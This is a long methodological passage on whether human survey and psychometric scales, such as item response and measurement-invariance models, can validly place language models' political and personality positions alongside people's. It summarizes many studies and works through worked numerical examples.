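In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a system on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, to predict each respondent's missing answers from the answers that person did give, rather than from a description of the person. They then combined the predictions using survey weights. Because each set of answers belongs to a real person, the data can preserve differences between people of the same age, sex and party. The system did well at predicting answers for years when the survey had left out a question,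 but only modestly on questions the survey had never asked.

Simulating more people does not correct a model's errors. Suppose 60 percent of the public supports a policy, but 65 percent of simulated people do. With 100 simulated answers, the usual margin of error is about 9 points, so the interval around 65 percent includes the true figure. With 10,000 answers, the margin is about 1 point and the interval excludes it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) therefore proposes choosing a number of simulated answers small enough for the interval to include the true figure with high probability.

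### Several models from one developer

Counting repeated answers from one model as separate participants is an error that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for its cost, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Twenty runs with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent answers.

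The same reasoning applies to models from the same developer, which often share training data and methods. If ten developers supply four models each and the correlation within a developer is 0.5, the 40 models provide as much information as 16 independent ones. This affects claims about language models in general, though not the position of any single model. All 41 models on the CES scale are on the Democratic side, but this is much weaker evidence about where the next model will fall than 41 independent cases would be.

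Parikh's study gives some idea of the dependence between models, although it used prompts such as "Name a tree" instead of political items. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. Parikh's simulations predicted about 43 such matches if models shared only general habits, such as how often they avoid the most common answer. Models from different developers also gave similar answers. With one vote per model in each category, the top answer received 75 percent of the votes on average, compared with 34 percent among people.

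Counting each developer as one respondent would overcorrect, since the two Llama 3.1 models leaned toward different parties on bills in Congress. A better check is to re-estimate the scale after removing each developer's models in turn. Parikh did something similar, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The check would be especially useful on the Supreme Court scale, where the models outnumber the justices.

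## Whether a shared question is the same question for both groups

Language models' positions on an opinion scale are comparable with people's only if the survey items work the same way for both. Political scientists have tested this assumption on legislators and voters, and it failed. They still disagree about whether the failure was large enough to matter. Studies of language models borrowed the same scaling method, so they have the same problem.

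### The argument for joint scaling

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Senators and voters answered the same item.
2. A senator and a voter at the same position are equally likely to say yes to it.
3. Therefore, if senators and voters answer it differently, their positions differ.

Anyone can check the first premise by comparing the wording. The second is the common-item assumption, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. An item is common to both groups if they translate their general politics into an answer in the same way. Lewis and Tausanovitch point out that asking both groups the same question is neither sufficient nor necessary for this.

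There are good reasons to doubt that survey respondents and legislators are answering the same question when both are asked about a bill. Survey respondents make a quick judgement with little information and nothing at stake. Legislators have staff who explain the consequences of a vote, and they hear from colleagues, outside groups and the press. A legislator may see a vote on what looks like an emergency relief bill mainly as a way to signal support for another legislator.

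Suppose a bill to cut taxes has β = 1 and α = 0 for voters, so half of the voters at position 0 support it. Senators at 0 want lower taxes just as much, but some of them vote no because of spending elsewhere in the bill. Their α is 0.5, so only 31 percent vote yes (Φ(−0.5) = 0.31). Researchers who assume α is 0 for both groups will place these senators at −0.5, to the left of voters with the same politics.

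Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when respondents at the same position on the scale answer an item differently because of their group. Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of detection methods, that a difference in answers between groups is not enough to show it. Democrats support a ban on assault rifles far more often than Republicans do, but the item still works the same way for both if a Democrat and a Republican at the same position are equally likely to support the ban.

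In the tax example, the senators' curve has the same shape as the voters' but is shifted. The discriminations can differ too. If β is 1 for voters and 0.2 for language models, with α = 0 for both, then a voter at 2 says yes with probability 0.98 and a model at 2 with probability 0.66. At −2 the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.34. Researchers who used the voters' curve for both groups would mistake models at either end of the scale for moderates.

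### What a second bridging item adds

A single bridging item can always be fitted by some shift and stretch, and the item in the earlier example gave δ₁ = 0.4 and δ₂ = 2. Suppose a second item has α = 0 and β = 1 on the voters' scale, and α\* = −1 and β\* = 1 on the senators' own scale. The same formulas now give δ₁ = (0 + 1)/1 = 1 and δ₂ = 1/1 = 1, so the two items imply different positions for the senators.

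| Position on the senators' scale | On the voters' scale, by the first item | On the voters' scale, by the second item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 |

The first item places a senator at −1 far to the left of a voter at 0, while the second places them level. No single shift and stretch can fit both items, so a joint model will predict some answers badly. Researchers can compare its fit with that of a model that gives each group its own item parameters. If the common-item assumption holds, the joint model should fit about as well, apart from sampling error.

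The disagreement does not show which item is flawed. One or both might work differently for the two groups. Agreement would not prove that both items are sound either, because they could be wrong by the same amount.

Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items that discriminate equally well. In one description, the first three items work identically for both groups, but members of the second group are somewhat more likely to say yes to the last two than members of the first group at the same position. In another description, a researcher assumes that the fifth item works identically for both groups and uses it to link the scales.

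| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in the second group's average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second description | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The two rows predict exactly the same answers, but the second moves the whole group 0.8 to the right and makes three good items look faulty. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states that, in models of this kind, researchers cannot separate the items' faults from a real difference between the groups unless they know at least one item that works the same way for both.

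One way to choose between the rows is to take the one with the smaller total departure from zero (1.4 in the first row, 2.6 in the second). When the items discriminate equally, this amounts to treating the median item as sound, which gives the right result here because three of the five items are sound. If three items had shifted in the same direction, it would give the wrong result, and the mistake could not be detected from the answers. No number of bridging items can therefore prove the common-item assumption, although several can refute it.

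### The test on legislators and voters

In a preliminary draft from 2013, Lewis and Tausanovitch ran this test on two datasets, one from a survey that Jessee had used to study the 2004 presidential election and the other from Bafumi and Herron. The survey Jessee used described 27 Senate votes and asked respondents how they would have voted. One of the votes was on an amendment requiring gun makers and sellers to include child safety locks. The average respondent answered 11 of the 27 questions, and the average senator had cast 23 of the 27 votes.

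For each set, Lewis and Tausanovitch fitted a joint model and a separate model, which let the bridging items have different parameters for legislators and voters. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

| Answers | Jessee's data, joint | Jessee's data, separate | Bafumi and Herron's data, joint | Bafumi and Herron's data, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 83.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
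| Voters on bridging items | 75.9 | 76.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Legislators on bridging items | 81.4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 88.4 |

They also computed Bayes factors, which compare how probable the answers are under each model. These favoured separate parameters by a factor of e⁶³⁹ for Jessee's data and e¹²⁵⁷ for Bafumi and Herron's.

Bayes factors this large can come from small differences when a survey has many answers. The fit statistics for Jessee's data imply about 120,000 answers. If separate item parameters for each group made each answer just 0.5 percent more probable, the likelihood of the full dataset would rise by a factor of nearly e⁶⁰⁰. A large enough survey will reject almost any exact assumption, so the Bayes factor shows that the item parameters differ but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

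The legislators' votes on bridging items are better evidence of its size. In Jessee's data, always guessing the more popular side would get 64.8 percent of these votes right. Using separate parameters for each group raises this by 23.5 points, while joint parameters raise it by only 16.6, so assuming common items loses almost a third of the improvement. Some of the separate model's advantage is automatic, because it has two extra parameters for each bridging item, but it also does better on a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters.

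The overall figures barely change because the senators' votes are a small part of the data. A hundred senators voting on 23 items supply about 2,300 answers. Getting 6.9 percent more of them right adds about 160 correct predictions, or 0.13 percent of all 120,000. Voters supply nearly all the answers to the bridging items, so the joint model's item parameters mostly reflect the voters' answers and fit the senators' less well.

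Lewis and Tausanovitch then asked how certain someone who still accepted the joint model could be about the distance between the groups. They shifted the legislators' estimated positions or changed their spread, and re-estimated the item parameters each time. In Jessee's data, shifting the legislators by half a standard deviation, or nearly doubling their spread, worsened the fit by no more than the common-item assumption already had. In Bafumi and Herron's data, the same was true of shifting them by a quarter of a standard deviation, or of doubling or halving their spread. For Bafumi and Herron's data, the draft uses 1,257 as the loss in log likelihood (the logarithm of the answers' probability) from the common-item assumption, but the figures in its table differ by 1,638, which would allow even larger changes.

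These ranges cover placements that someone who tolerates the joint model's misfit has no obvious reason to reject, because they add no more misfit. They are not margins of error in the usual sense. The possible change in spread is the more serious problem for Bafumi and Herron's conclusion that members of Congress are more extreme than their voters. A shift to the right would make Republican members look more extreme and Democratic members less so, but halving the spread would move both parties' members toward the centre.

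Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call "Votes"*, provide evidence of one cause. In three survey experiments, they asked more than 9,000 respondents how they would vote on actual bills and gave some of them information that members of Congress would have had: how each party had voted, only the overall margin, or the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the effect on the budget. All three kinds of information changed the level of support.

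Respondents who saw the party figures took less centrist positions, closer to those of their own party's legislators, so the legislators looked less extreme by comparison. The budget estimates also changed answers even though they contained no party cue, so following the party may not be the whole explanation. The party figures had less effect on respondents who felt confident about judging the policy area, which suggests that people used them to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hill and Huber found similar effects of party information on opinions about Supreme Court cases.

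Language models lack the same information when they vote on bare descriptions of bills. This fits the earlier explanation of why they look moderate among members of Congress.

### Whether the failure changes the positions

Item parameters can differ enough between groups to fail a statistical test but not enough to change anyone's position much. Jessee tested for this in 2016 with a method that Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2023) describe in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*. The method fits separate models for legislators and voters, then places each group using the other's item parameters. If the resulting positions resemble those from joint scaling, the choice of parameters makes little difference.

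In the 2008 CES, Jessee found similar positions whether the item parameters came from the voters, the House or the Senate. Hill and Huber note that Lewis and Tausanovitch found a statistical difference between legislators' votes and survey answers, as did Jessee, but that the two studies disagreed about whether joint scaling was still useful. The two studies' conclusions are compatible because they used different surveys. To support claims about distance, however, the positions must correlate, and the gap between the average legislator and the average voter, relative to the voters' spread, must also stay about the same whichever parameters researchers use.

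Shiraito and colleagues used the 2008 data to ask which voters can share a scale with legislators. Their method sorts respondents into clusters, each with its own item parameters, and estimates the number of clusters from the data. They kept 550 legislators in one cluster and let 32,800 voters either join it or form others. Eight bridging items connected the two groups, on topics such as withdrawing troops from Iraq, the minimum wage and the bank bailout.

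The legislators' cluster contained 15,732 voters, or 48 percent. In two other clusters, the items' discriminations correlated strongly with the legislators', so Shiraito and colleagues counted those voters as sharing the legislators' item parameters too. That brought the total to 24,102, or 73 percent. They concluded that the remaining 27 percent could not be compared with legislators. Older voters and those more interested in politics were more likely to be in the comparable group, and Black and Hispanic voters were less likely than white voters to be.

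This is a partial reply to Lewis and Tausanovitch. Joint scaling may work for most voters even if it fails for the electorate as a whole. But a comparison restricted to the 73 percent would not describe the whole public, and the 73 percent figure is uncertain. Highly correlated discriminations also do not guarantee equal cut points or equal units. Eight yes-or-no answers allow only 256 response patterns, which is little information for deciding which set of curves a voter follows.

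The evidence that two groups of voters exist depends on how heavily one penalizes extra parameters. Shiraito and colleagues report BIC and AIC. Lower scores are better on both, and BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily in a large sample.

| Model | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One set of item parameters for everyone | 407,034 | 370,215 |
| Voters from the three similar clusters kept with the legislators | 407,427 | 365,821 |
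| All voters free to change clusters | 408,016 | 355,419 |

BIC favours a single set of parameters, as in ordinary joint scaling, and AIC favours the most flexible model, which lets all voters move. The model behind the 73 percent comes second on both. Shiraito and colleagues call it unequivocally better than the most flexible model, but it is worse on their own AIC figures.

### Why good overall fit says little about models

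Jessee's check is hard to apply to language models. Placing models using item parameters estimated from people is easy, but placing people using the models' parameters requires estimating those parameters from a few dozen models that often agree. If all 41 models on the CES scale support a proposal, their answers cannot show where its cut point is.

A scale can have good overall fit and still measure the models badly, because the models supply only 0.07 percent of the answers. Suppose the scale predicts 80 percent of the voters' answers correctly but only half of the models' answers, which is no better than tossing a coin. The overall figure would drop only from 80 percent to 79.98. The 32 percent of variation that Aldahoul and colleagues report for their CES scale likewise depends almost entirely on the voters' answers.

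The senators in Jessee's data made up a larger share of the respondents than the models do here, yet their misfit barely showed in the overall figures. On the Supreme Court scale, the models outnumber the justices, so much of the misfit would show up in the justices' votes instead.

### An item-by-item test

A more informative test would examine how well item parameters estimated from people predict the models' answers to each item. Researchers would first estimate every α and β from people's answers alone. To test one item, they would estimate each model's position from its other 45 answers, then use the item's curve to compute the probability of the answer the model gave. They would leave out the tested item because its answer would otherwise pull the estimated position toward one that made that answer look likely.

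Suppose 40 models are all at −1 on the scale, and the item is a liberal proposal with β = −1 and α = 0.5. People at −1 support it with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69, so about 28 of the models should support it. If only 12 do, the item probably works differently for models. Even if the 40 models provide only as much information as 16 independent ones, the shortfall is more than three standard deviations.

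The same probabilities can be used to count unlikely answers, and this count would measure consistency better than variance does. If voters at a model's position typically give two unlikely answers out of 46 and the model gives nine, its position summarizes its answers poorly. Too few unlikely answers would also be informative, because a model that always gives the most probable answer for its position would fit the curves better than real people, who sometimes depart from the pattern whatever their position.

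Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, ran a test of this kind outside politics. They used 14 items on which 6,245 South Korean adults had rated their ability to do things such as sending files on a computer or mobile device. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then answered the items in the role of each of 1,300 described people. Song and Hong kept the item parameters fixed at the values estimated from the human answers and computed infit for each item. This statistic compares the actual prediction errors with the errors expected from the curves, and it should be close to 1 if the curves fit the answers.

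The fit statistic was between 0.45 and 0.68 for 12 of the 14 items, which means the simulated people were too predictable. It was 1.46 and 1.78 for the other two items, both about scanning for malware. Relative to the rest, these two were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people, enough to divide the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings by about six. Cronbach's alpha, a common check of internal consistency, would not have revealed either problem, because it was about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 for the model's answers, close to the value for the human ones.

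Researchers have known for years that items can work differently for people and machines. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Lalor and colleagues scored language-processing systems in 2016 on a test they had calibrated on people. In 2019, they found discrepancies between what was difficult for people and what was difficult for neural networks.

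If researchers have a model's answer probabilities, they can compare them directly with the human curves. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) treats a model's probabilities as those of one imaginary test taker with a given ability. For the liberal proposal above, people at −1 have a 0.69 probability of support. A model at −1 with a probability of 0.99 would lean the same way, but much more strongly. This comparison depends on the temperature setting, so researchers would have to choose one before looking at the results.

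The CES data suit the test well because Aldahoul and colleagues have already fitted a two-parameter logistic model to the 46 items for another purpose. The gun items are an obvious place to look, since Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 3 score as conservative on them but are on the Democratic side overall. A surprising answer would not always mean that an item works differently for a model, though. Wallin and Huang warn that items can appear to work differently when the scale leaves out a relevant dimension, and some people combine liberal views on healthcare with conservative views on guns. If voters with that combination answered the gun items as these models do, a second dimension would explain the result without any fault in the items.

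Even a model that passed on every item could have a tendency that shifted all its answers by the same amount, as in Wallin and Huang's five-item example. The shift is harmless if the model's position only summarizes its answers, because the model answers just as a person at that position would. It matters when researchers use the position to predict what the model will do outside the questionnaire, where the tendency may be absent.

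## Tests of whether questionnaires measure the same thing in people and models

Song and Hong checked a questionnaire item by item, which makes sense if most of the items measure the same thing in people and in the model. Psychologists often test that assumption before using a questionnaire in a new population. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in both populations. Researchers have tested measurement invariance in language models mostly with personality questionnaires, and models have usually failed at the first step. But some of these tests would probably have failed even if every item worked identically for models and people, and none of the tests used political items.

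### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

The tests start from an equation for the answer to a rating item, such as a statement that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The trait is whatever the questionnaire is meant to measure, such as extraversion or, on an opinion scale, conservatism. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose trait is zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept and loading correspond roughly to α and the discrimination in the two-parameter model, which handles yes-or-no answers. The error covers everything else that affects the answer.

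Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, distinguish three main degrees of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Degree | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the trait | Only whether both groups show the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences and relationships within each group |
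| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' averages |

Suppose three items ask whether the country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. In people, all three reflect one attitude to immigration. If a model's answer to the item about support depended on its stance on public spending instead, the questionnaire would fail at the configural level, and a single immigration score would not describe that model.

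Metric invariance gives the trait the same unit in both groups. Suppose that instruction tuning raises models' average answer by 0.8 points. That is a change of one unit in the trait if the models' loading is 0.8, as it is for people, but two units if their loading is 0.4. If the loadings are equal, researchers can say, for example, that tuning moved the models half the distance between weak and strong Democrats, but they still can't say where the models started.

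Claiming that a model is to the left or right of a group requires scalar invariance, the third degree, because a group's average answer to an item is its intercept plus the loading times its average trait. Suppose higher answers are more conservative, people's intercept is 4 and the loading is 0.8. If models average 3.2 and share people's intercept, their average position is −1, to the left of the average person at 0. But if models give lower answers than people at the same position, so that their intercept is 3.2, their average position is 0 and the whole difference in answers comes from the item.

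Researchers test the degrees in order. They fit the same structure to each group separately, then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and check how much worse the fit becomes. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the equations reproduce the relationships between items well. By one rule of thumb, a drop in CFI of up to about 0.01 is acceptable at each step. If the structure does not fit both groups, there is no reason to run the later tests.

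### Personality questionnaires

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) carried out an early test of this kind using the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits, including extraversion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave almost the same answers every time, even at higher temperatures, so there was too little variation to analyse. The researchers therefore had these two models and Llama 2 answer as 100 different people, each described in a few short statements, such as that the person is vegan or practises yoga.

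In human samples, the items form five distinct blocks, one for each trait, but none of the models reproduced them. The table gives the comparative fit index (CFI) for three versions of the human structure, with each item presented in a new conversation. Values of 0.95 or more count as acceptable.

| Respondents | Each trait separately | Each trait split into three facets | All five traits together |
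|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The human answers also miss the threshold, and the last human figure comes from a different questionnaire. People's answers to the BFI-2 reached or came close to acceptable fit once the equations allowed for a general tendency to agree, but Sühr and colleagues could not estimate the same extension for any language model. No language model passed the configural stage, so they did not test the loadings or intercepts. Yet Llama 2's answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, almost the same as the human 0.87, so a researcher who checked only internal consistency would not have noticed a problem.

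The result is about simulated people, not the models' own personalities. It also depends on the descriptions, because a few statements about hobbies and jobs may give little indication of how anxious or organized someone is. A model's answers can't vary along five separate traits if the descriptions don't.

This problem is more serious in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025), which used no descriptions. Six models each answered a 32-item questionnaire 1,000 times. The items covered styles of humour, such as joking to cope with stress or teasing others. For each model, Münker computed the correlations between all 496 pairs of items and compared them with the correlations in the answers of 1,071 people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between models and people ranged from −0.07 to 0.16, whereas random subsamples of 100 people had an average similarity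 of 0.82 with one another.

The study's design nearly guarantees this contrast. Human answers correlate because someone who teases people in one situation tends to do so in others. Runs of the same model have no such lasting differences. Each prompt included the previous five questions and answers, which could link neighbouring items but not the questionnaire as a whole. If the answers within a run were independent, the similarity to people would usually be between about −0.09 and 0.09, and four of the six models are in that range. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the items mean something different to models.

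Digital twins allow a fairer test because they can differ from one another in the ways that people do. A twin is a model that answers as one survey respondent, with that person's earlier answers in the prompt. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, created twins with four recent models and compared them with the real respondents on two personality questionnaires. They varied how much information about the respondent they put in the prompt, from demographic traits alone to everything available.

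On the first questionnaire, Gemma 4 reproduced the five expected groups of items whatever the prompt contained. The other three models did so with only some prompts (just one for Qwen 3.5 Plus). None achieved metric invariance. More than half of the items had different loadings for twins and people, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. On the second questionnaire, the twins usually matched the human structure only after Zhang and Ma removed some items. Zhang and Ma counted this as partial metric invariance because the loadings differed on fewer than half of the items. The real respondents' answers to the second questionnaire did not form five clean groups either.

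Partial invariance is a considerable improvement on the results from 2023, but after researchers drop the items that do not fit, the remaining ones may cover less of the trait. Zhang and Ma's method also tests only structure and loadings. Even if every item had fit, they could not have said whether the twins were more or less extraverted on average than the people they imitated.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports four studies that compare simulated respondents with people using configural, metric and scalar tests, the last of which checks whether intercepts are equal. The first study failed all three tests, the second passed the configural test and part of the metric one, and the last two passed all three. The paper suggests that scales developed on simulated respondents may carry over to people better than the reverse. It also warns against treating repeated draws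 from one model as independent people, a warning that applies equally to the passes and the failures.

### What distinguishes one model from another

Simulated respondents are poor evidence about a model's own position. Another approach is to treat each model as one respondent and find out what distinguishes the models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion regulation, well-being and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, then applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores.

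The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance between models, and the second explained 12.0 percent. The first correlated, positively or negatively, at more than 0.5 with 32 of the 45 scores, including those for empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. Models from the same company could score very differently on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while the highest score in the set was 8.05.

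To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed less on some items, including those about mental imagery and inner speech. A score combining each model's original answers to these less disputed items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis then judged 289 of the items on six properties. Models high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones, and the link with social desirability was stronger. Together, the six properties explained 22 percent of the variation in how items related to the component.

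The 47.1 percent has no human figure for comparison, because people rated the items but did not answer the questionnaires. The scoring method also favours a shared component, because it gave most weight to the items that best captured the main difference between models on each questionnaire, whether or not that difference was related to the intended trait. But *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) did include human answers, and found that response habits explain most of the variation between models and little of the variation between people.

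Only part of this is likely to apply to opinion surveys. A model that declines to claim feelings will disagree with "I often feel sad", but it can support a minimum wage without claiming to feel anything. Social desirability is a more plausible problem, because some political answers sound kinder or more respectable than others.

### Attitudes and political items

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested attitudes instead of personality by giving 17 models established scales of sexism, racism and moral values. The racism scale most resembles a political survey. For example, one of its statements is that Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they tried harder.

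Jung and colleagues first checked reliability, or how often an answer stayed the same when something irrelevant changed. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 American participants. They did much worse when the answer options were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 percent of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 percent on the sexism scale.

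The next test was convergent validity, which requires scores to correlate with other scores as theory predicts. Sexism and racism are somewhat correlated in people, and the correlation across the models was 0.47. With only 17 models, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. A general tendency to reject offensive statements would also produce a positive correlation, even without any more specific attitude.

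Finally, they compared the scores with behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The correlations were weak or negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Counting such words is a rough measure of sexism, and another task might have given a different result. Still, the scores did not predict the behaviour these scales would be most useful for predicting.

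These are tests of reliability and validity, not of invariance. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because they did not think anyone knew what a proper sample of models would be. There appears to be no published test of configural, metric or scalar invariance between models and people on political items, although the CES answers that Aldahoul and colleagues collected could be used for part of one.

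The closest evidence on political structure comes from *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026). The researchers used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had repeatedly chosen between two policy proposals. Models made the same choices while playing the role of each person. The researchers then estimated a two-dimensional map of people and proposals from each set of choices.

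In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions on the map varied much less than the real people's. Their variance was 0.4 to 10.5 percent as large, so their standard deviation was at most about a third as large. In Chile, the proposals were also arranged differently. The real and simulated distances between proposals had a correlation of at most 0.14, which suggests that the real and simulated people's choices did not reflect the same underlying dimensions.

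The left-right divide in Qwen3-32B's simulated answers depended on a few words in the prompt. When the prompt gave a Chilean's left-right position only as a number, the simulated left and right split over the proposals in roughly the opposite way to the real left and right (a correlation of −0.44). When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends of the scale as extreme left and extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41. An invariance test on political items would therefore apply only to the combination of model and prompt tested.

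Researchers have also tested for differential item functioning in neighbouring fields. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared how models and people rate hate speech, and its item-level analysis suggests that models read the severe items more literally than people do but apply the overall label more broadly. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*) compared six chatbots with students on exam questions. One of their two methods flagged 10 of 22 chemistry questions, some easier and some harder for the chatbots than for students of the same overall ability.

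Zeinfeld and colleagues also used a check that would suit political items. They replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times to see how often it flagged each question when the groups did not really differ. But they counted 20 runs of each chatbot as 20 students, so the check does not show how many false alarms would come from having only six chatbots.

### Too few models, and too alike

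Factor analysis estimates loadings from the correlations between items, so it needs many respondents who differ from one another. The 46 CES items have 1,035 pairwise correlations. With 41 independent respondents, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.16. If shared developers reduced the models to the equivalent of 16 independent respondents, the standard error would be about 0.26. The most common estimation method does not work when there are fewer respondents than items. An item that every model answers the same way also has no correlations to analyse.

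Collecting more models does not help if they all hold similar positions. The covariance between two items is the product of their loadings and the variance of the trait. Suppose both loadings are 0.8 and each item's error variance is 0.36. In people, with a trait variance of 1, the two items correlate at 0.64. If the items have the same loadings and error variance in models, but the models' trait variance is only 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.08. The results would show almost no sign of the trait, and other differences between the models would dominate.

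The structure studies are therefore weaker evidence against placing models on a human scale than they first appear. A failure at the configural stage can mean that the items measure something else in models, or only that the models differ too little on the trait. The second explanation is plausible because all 41 models on the CES scale are on the Democratic side. Having models simulate people does not avoid the problem, because Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's simulated people also varied little.

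Researchers could use average answers to run a test that does not need varied models. They would take the models' average answer to each item and subtract the intercept estimated from people. If the items work the same way for both groups, the remainder should be proportional to the loading. For models at −1, the average answer should be 0.8 points below the intercept on an item with a loading of 0.8, and 0.3 points below on an item with a loading of 0.3. If both averages are 0.8 points below, at least one item works differently for models. This would test the intercepts, which matter most for placing a model to the left or right of a group, but only if the loadings differ enough between items. If the loadings were equal, a uniform shift in the answers would look the same as a difference in position.

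### When human groups fail the same tests

One defence of these comparisons is that comparisons between groups of people often fail the tests as well. Leitgöb and colleagues write that exact invariance often fails when researchers compare many countries or distant periods, and they cite a review which found that only a small share of comparative studies in the social sciences test for it. By that standard, researchers who place models on human scales without a test are following normal practice.

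Survey methodologists have responded partly by relaxing the requirement. One approach allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. Another, called alignment, accepts larger differences on a few items if most items work the same way. That condition is reasonable for many human comparisons, but if training shifted a model's answers in one direction on most items, alignment would fail in the same way as the median rule in Wallin and Huang's example.

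The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart reject invariance within countries as the test of a cross-national comparison. They argue that the test should be whether countries' average scores relate to outside conditions, such as the strength of democracy, as theory predicts. This argument is serious because a scale that predicts such conditions correctly across dozens of countries must be measuring something, even if its items correlate with one another differently in each country.

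Relying on prediction instead of invariance does little to justify using these questionnaires with language models, because models have done badly on tests of prediction too. Jung and colleagues found weak or negative links between attitude scores and behaviour. Among Barmettler's eight models, those further left on the Swiss questionnaire were no more likely to side with the left in referendums, though that sample is tiny and the link might be stronger for other behaviour.

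When a questionnaire fails these tests between human groups, comparisons with models are no safer. If Germans and Americans use an item differently, that is a reason to doubt comparisons of their averages, but it is no evidence that a model uses the item as either group does. Germans and Americans also share much that a model lacks, including a lifetime of paying taxes and living under the policies in question.

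Doubt about invariance matters less when the gap between a model and a human group is large. Suppose the average loading is 0.8 and a model appears to be 1.5 units to the left of a group. Different intercepts could explain the whole gap only if models gave answers 1.2 points lower on average than people at the same position, which is a large shift on a seven-point scale. For a gap of 0.2 units, a shift of 0.16 points would be enough. The claim that tuned models are to the left of the median American voter can therefore hold despite substantial non-invariance, but the claim that a particular model is to the left of the average strong Democrat often can't, because many models are close to that average.

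### Questionnaires written for models

Some researchers would rather stop giving human questionnaires to models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They propose that researchers instead identify the behaviours that distinguish models, write items about them, estimate the factor loadings from a sample of models, and check whether the scores predict behaviour.

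Studying models has one clear advantage over psychology because researchers can retrain a model or change a single feature of the prompt and observe the effect directly. Sampling remains a problem. Sühr and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them derived from very few pretrained ones. They leave open what a representative sample would be, and whether a questionnaire could stay valid while models change so quickly.

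Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire of this kind. Twenty-five models answered 300 items 30 times each, on habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Contreras kept 100 items, which formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors had high internal consistency, reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and did not match the Big Five human personality traits.

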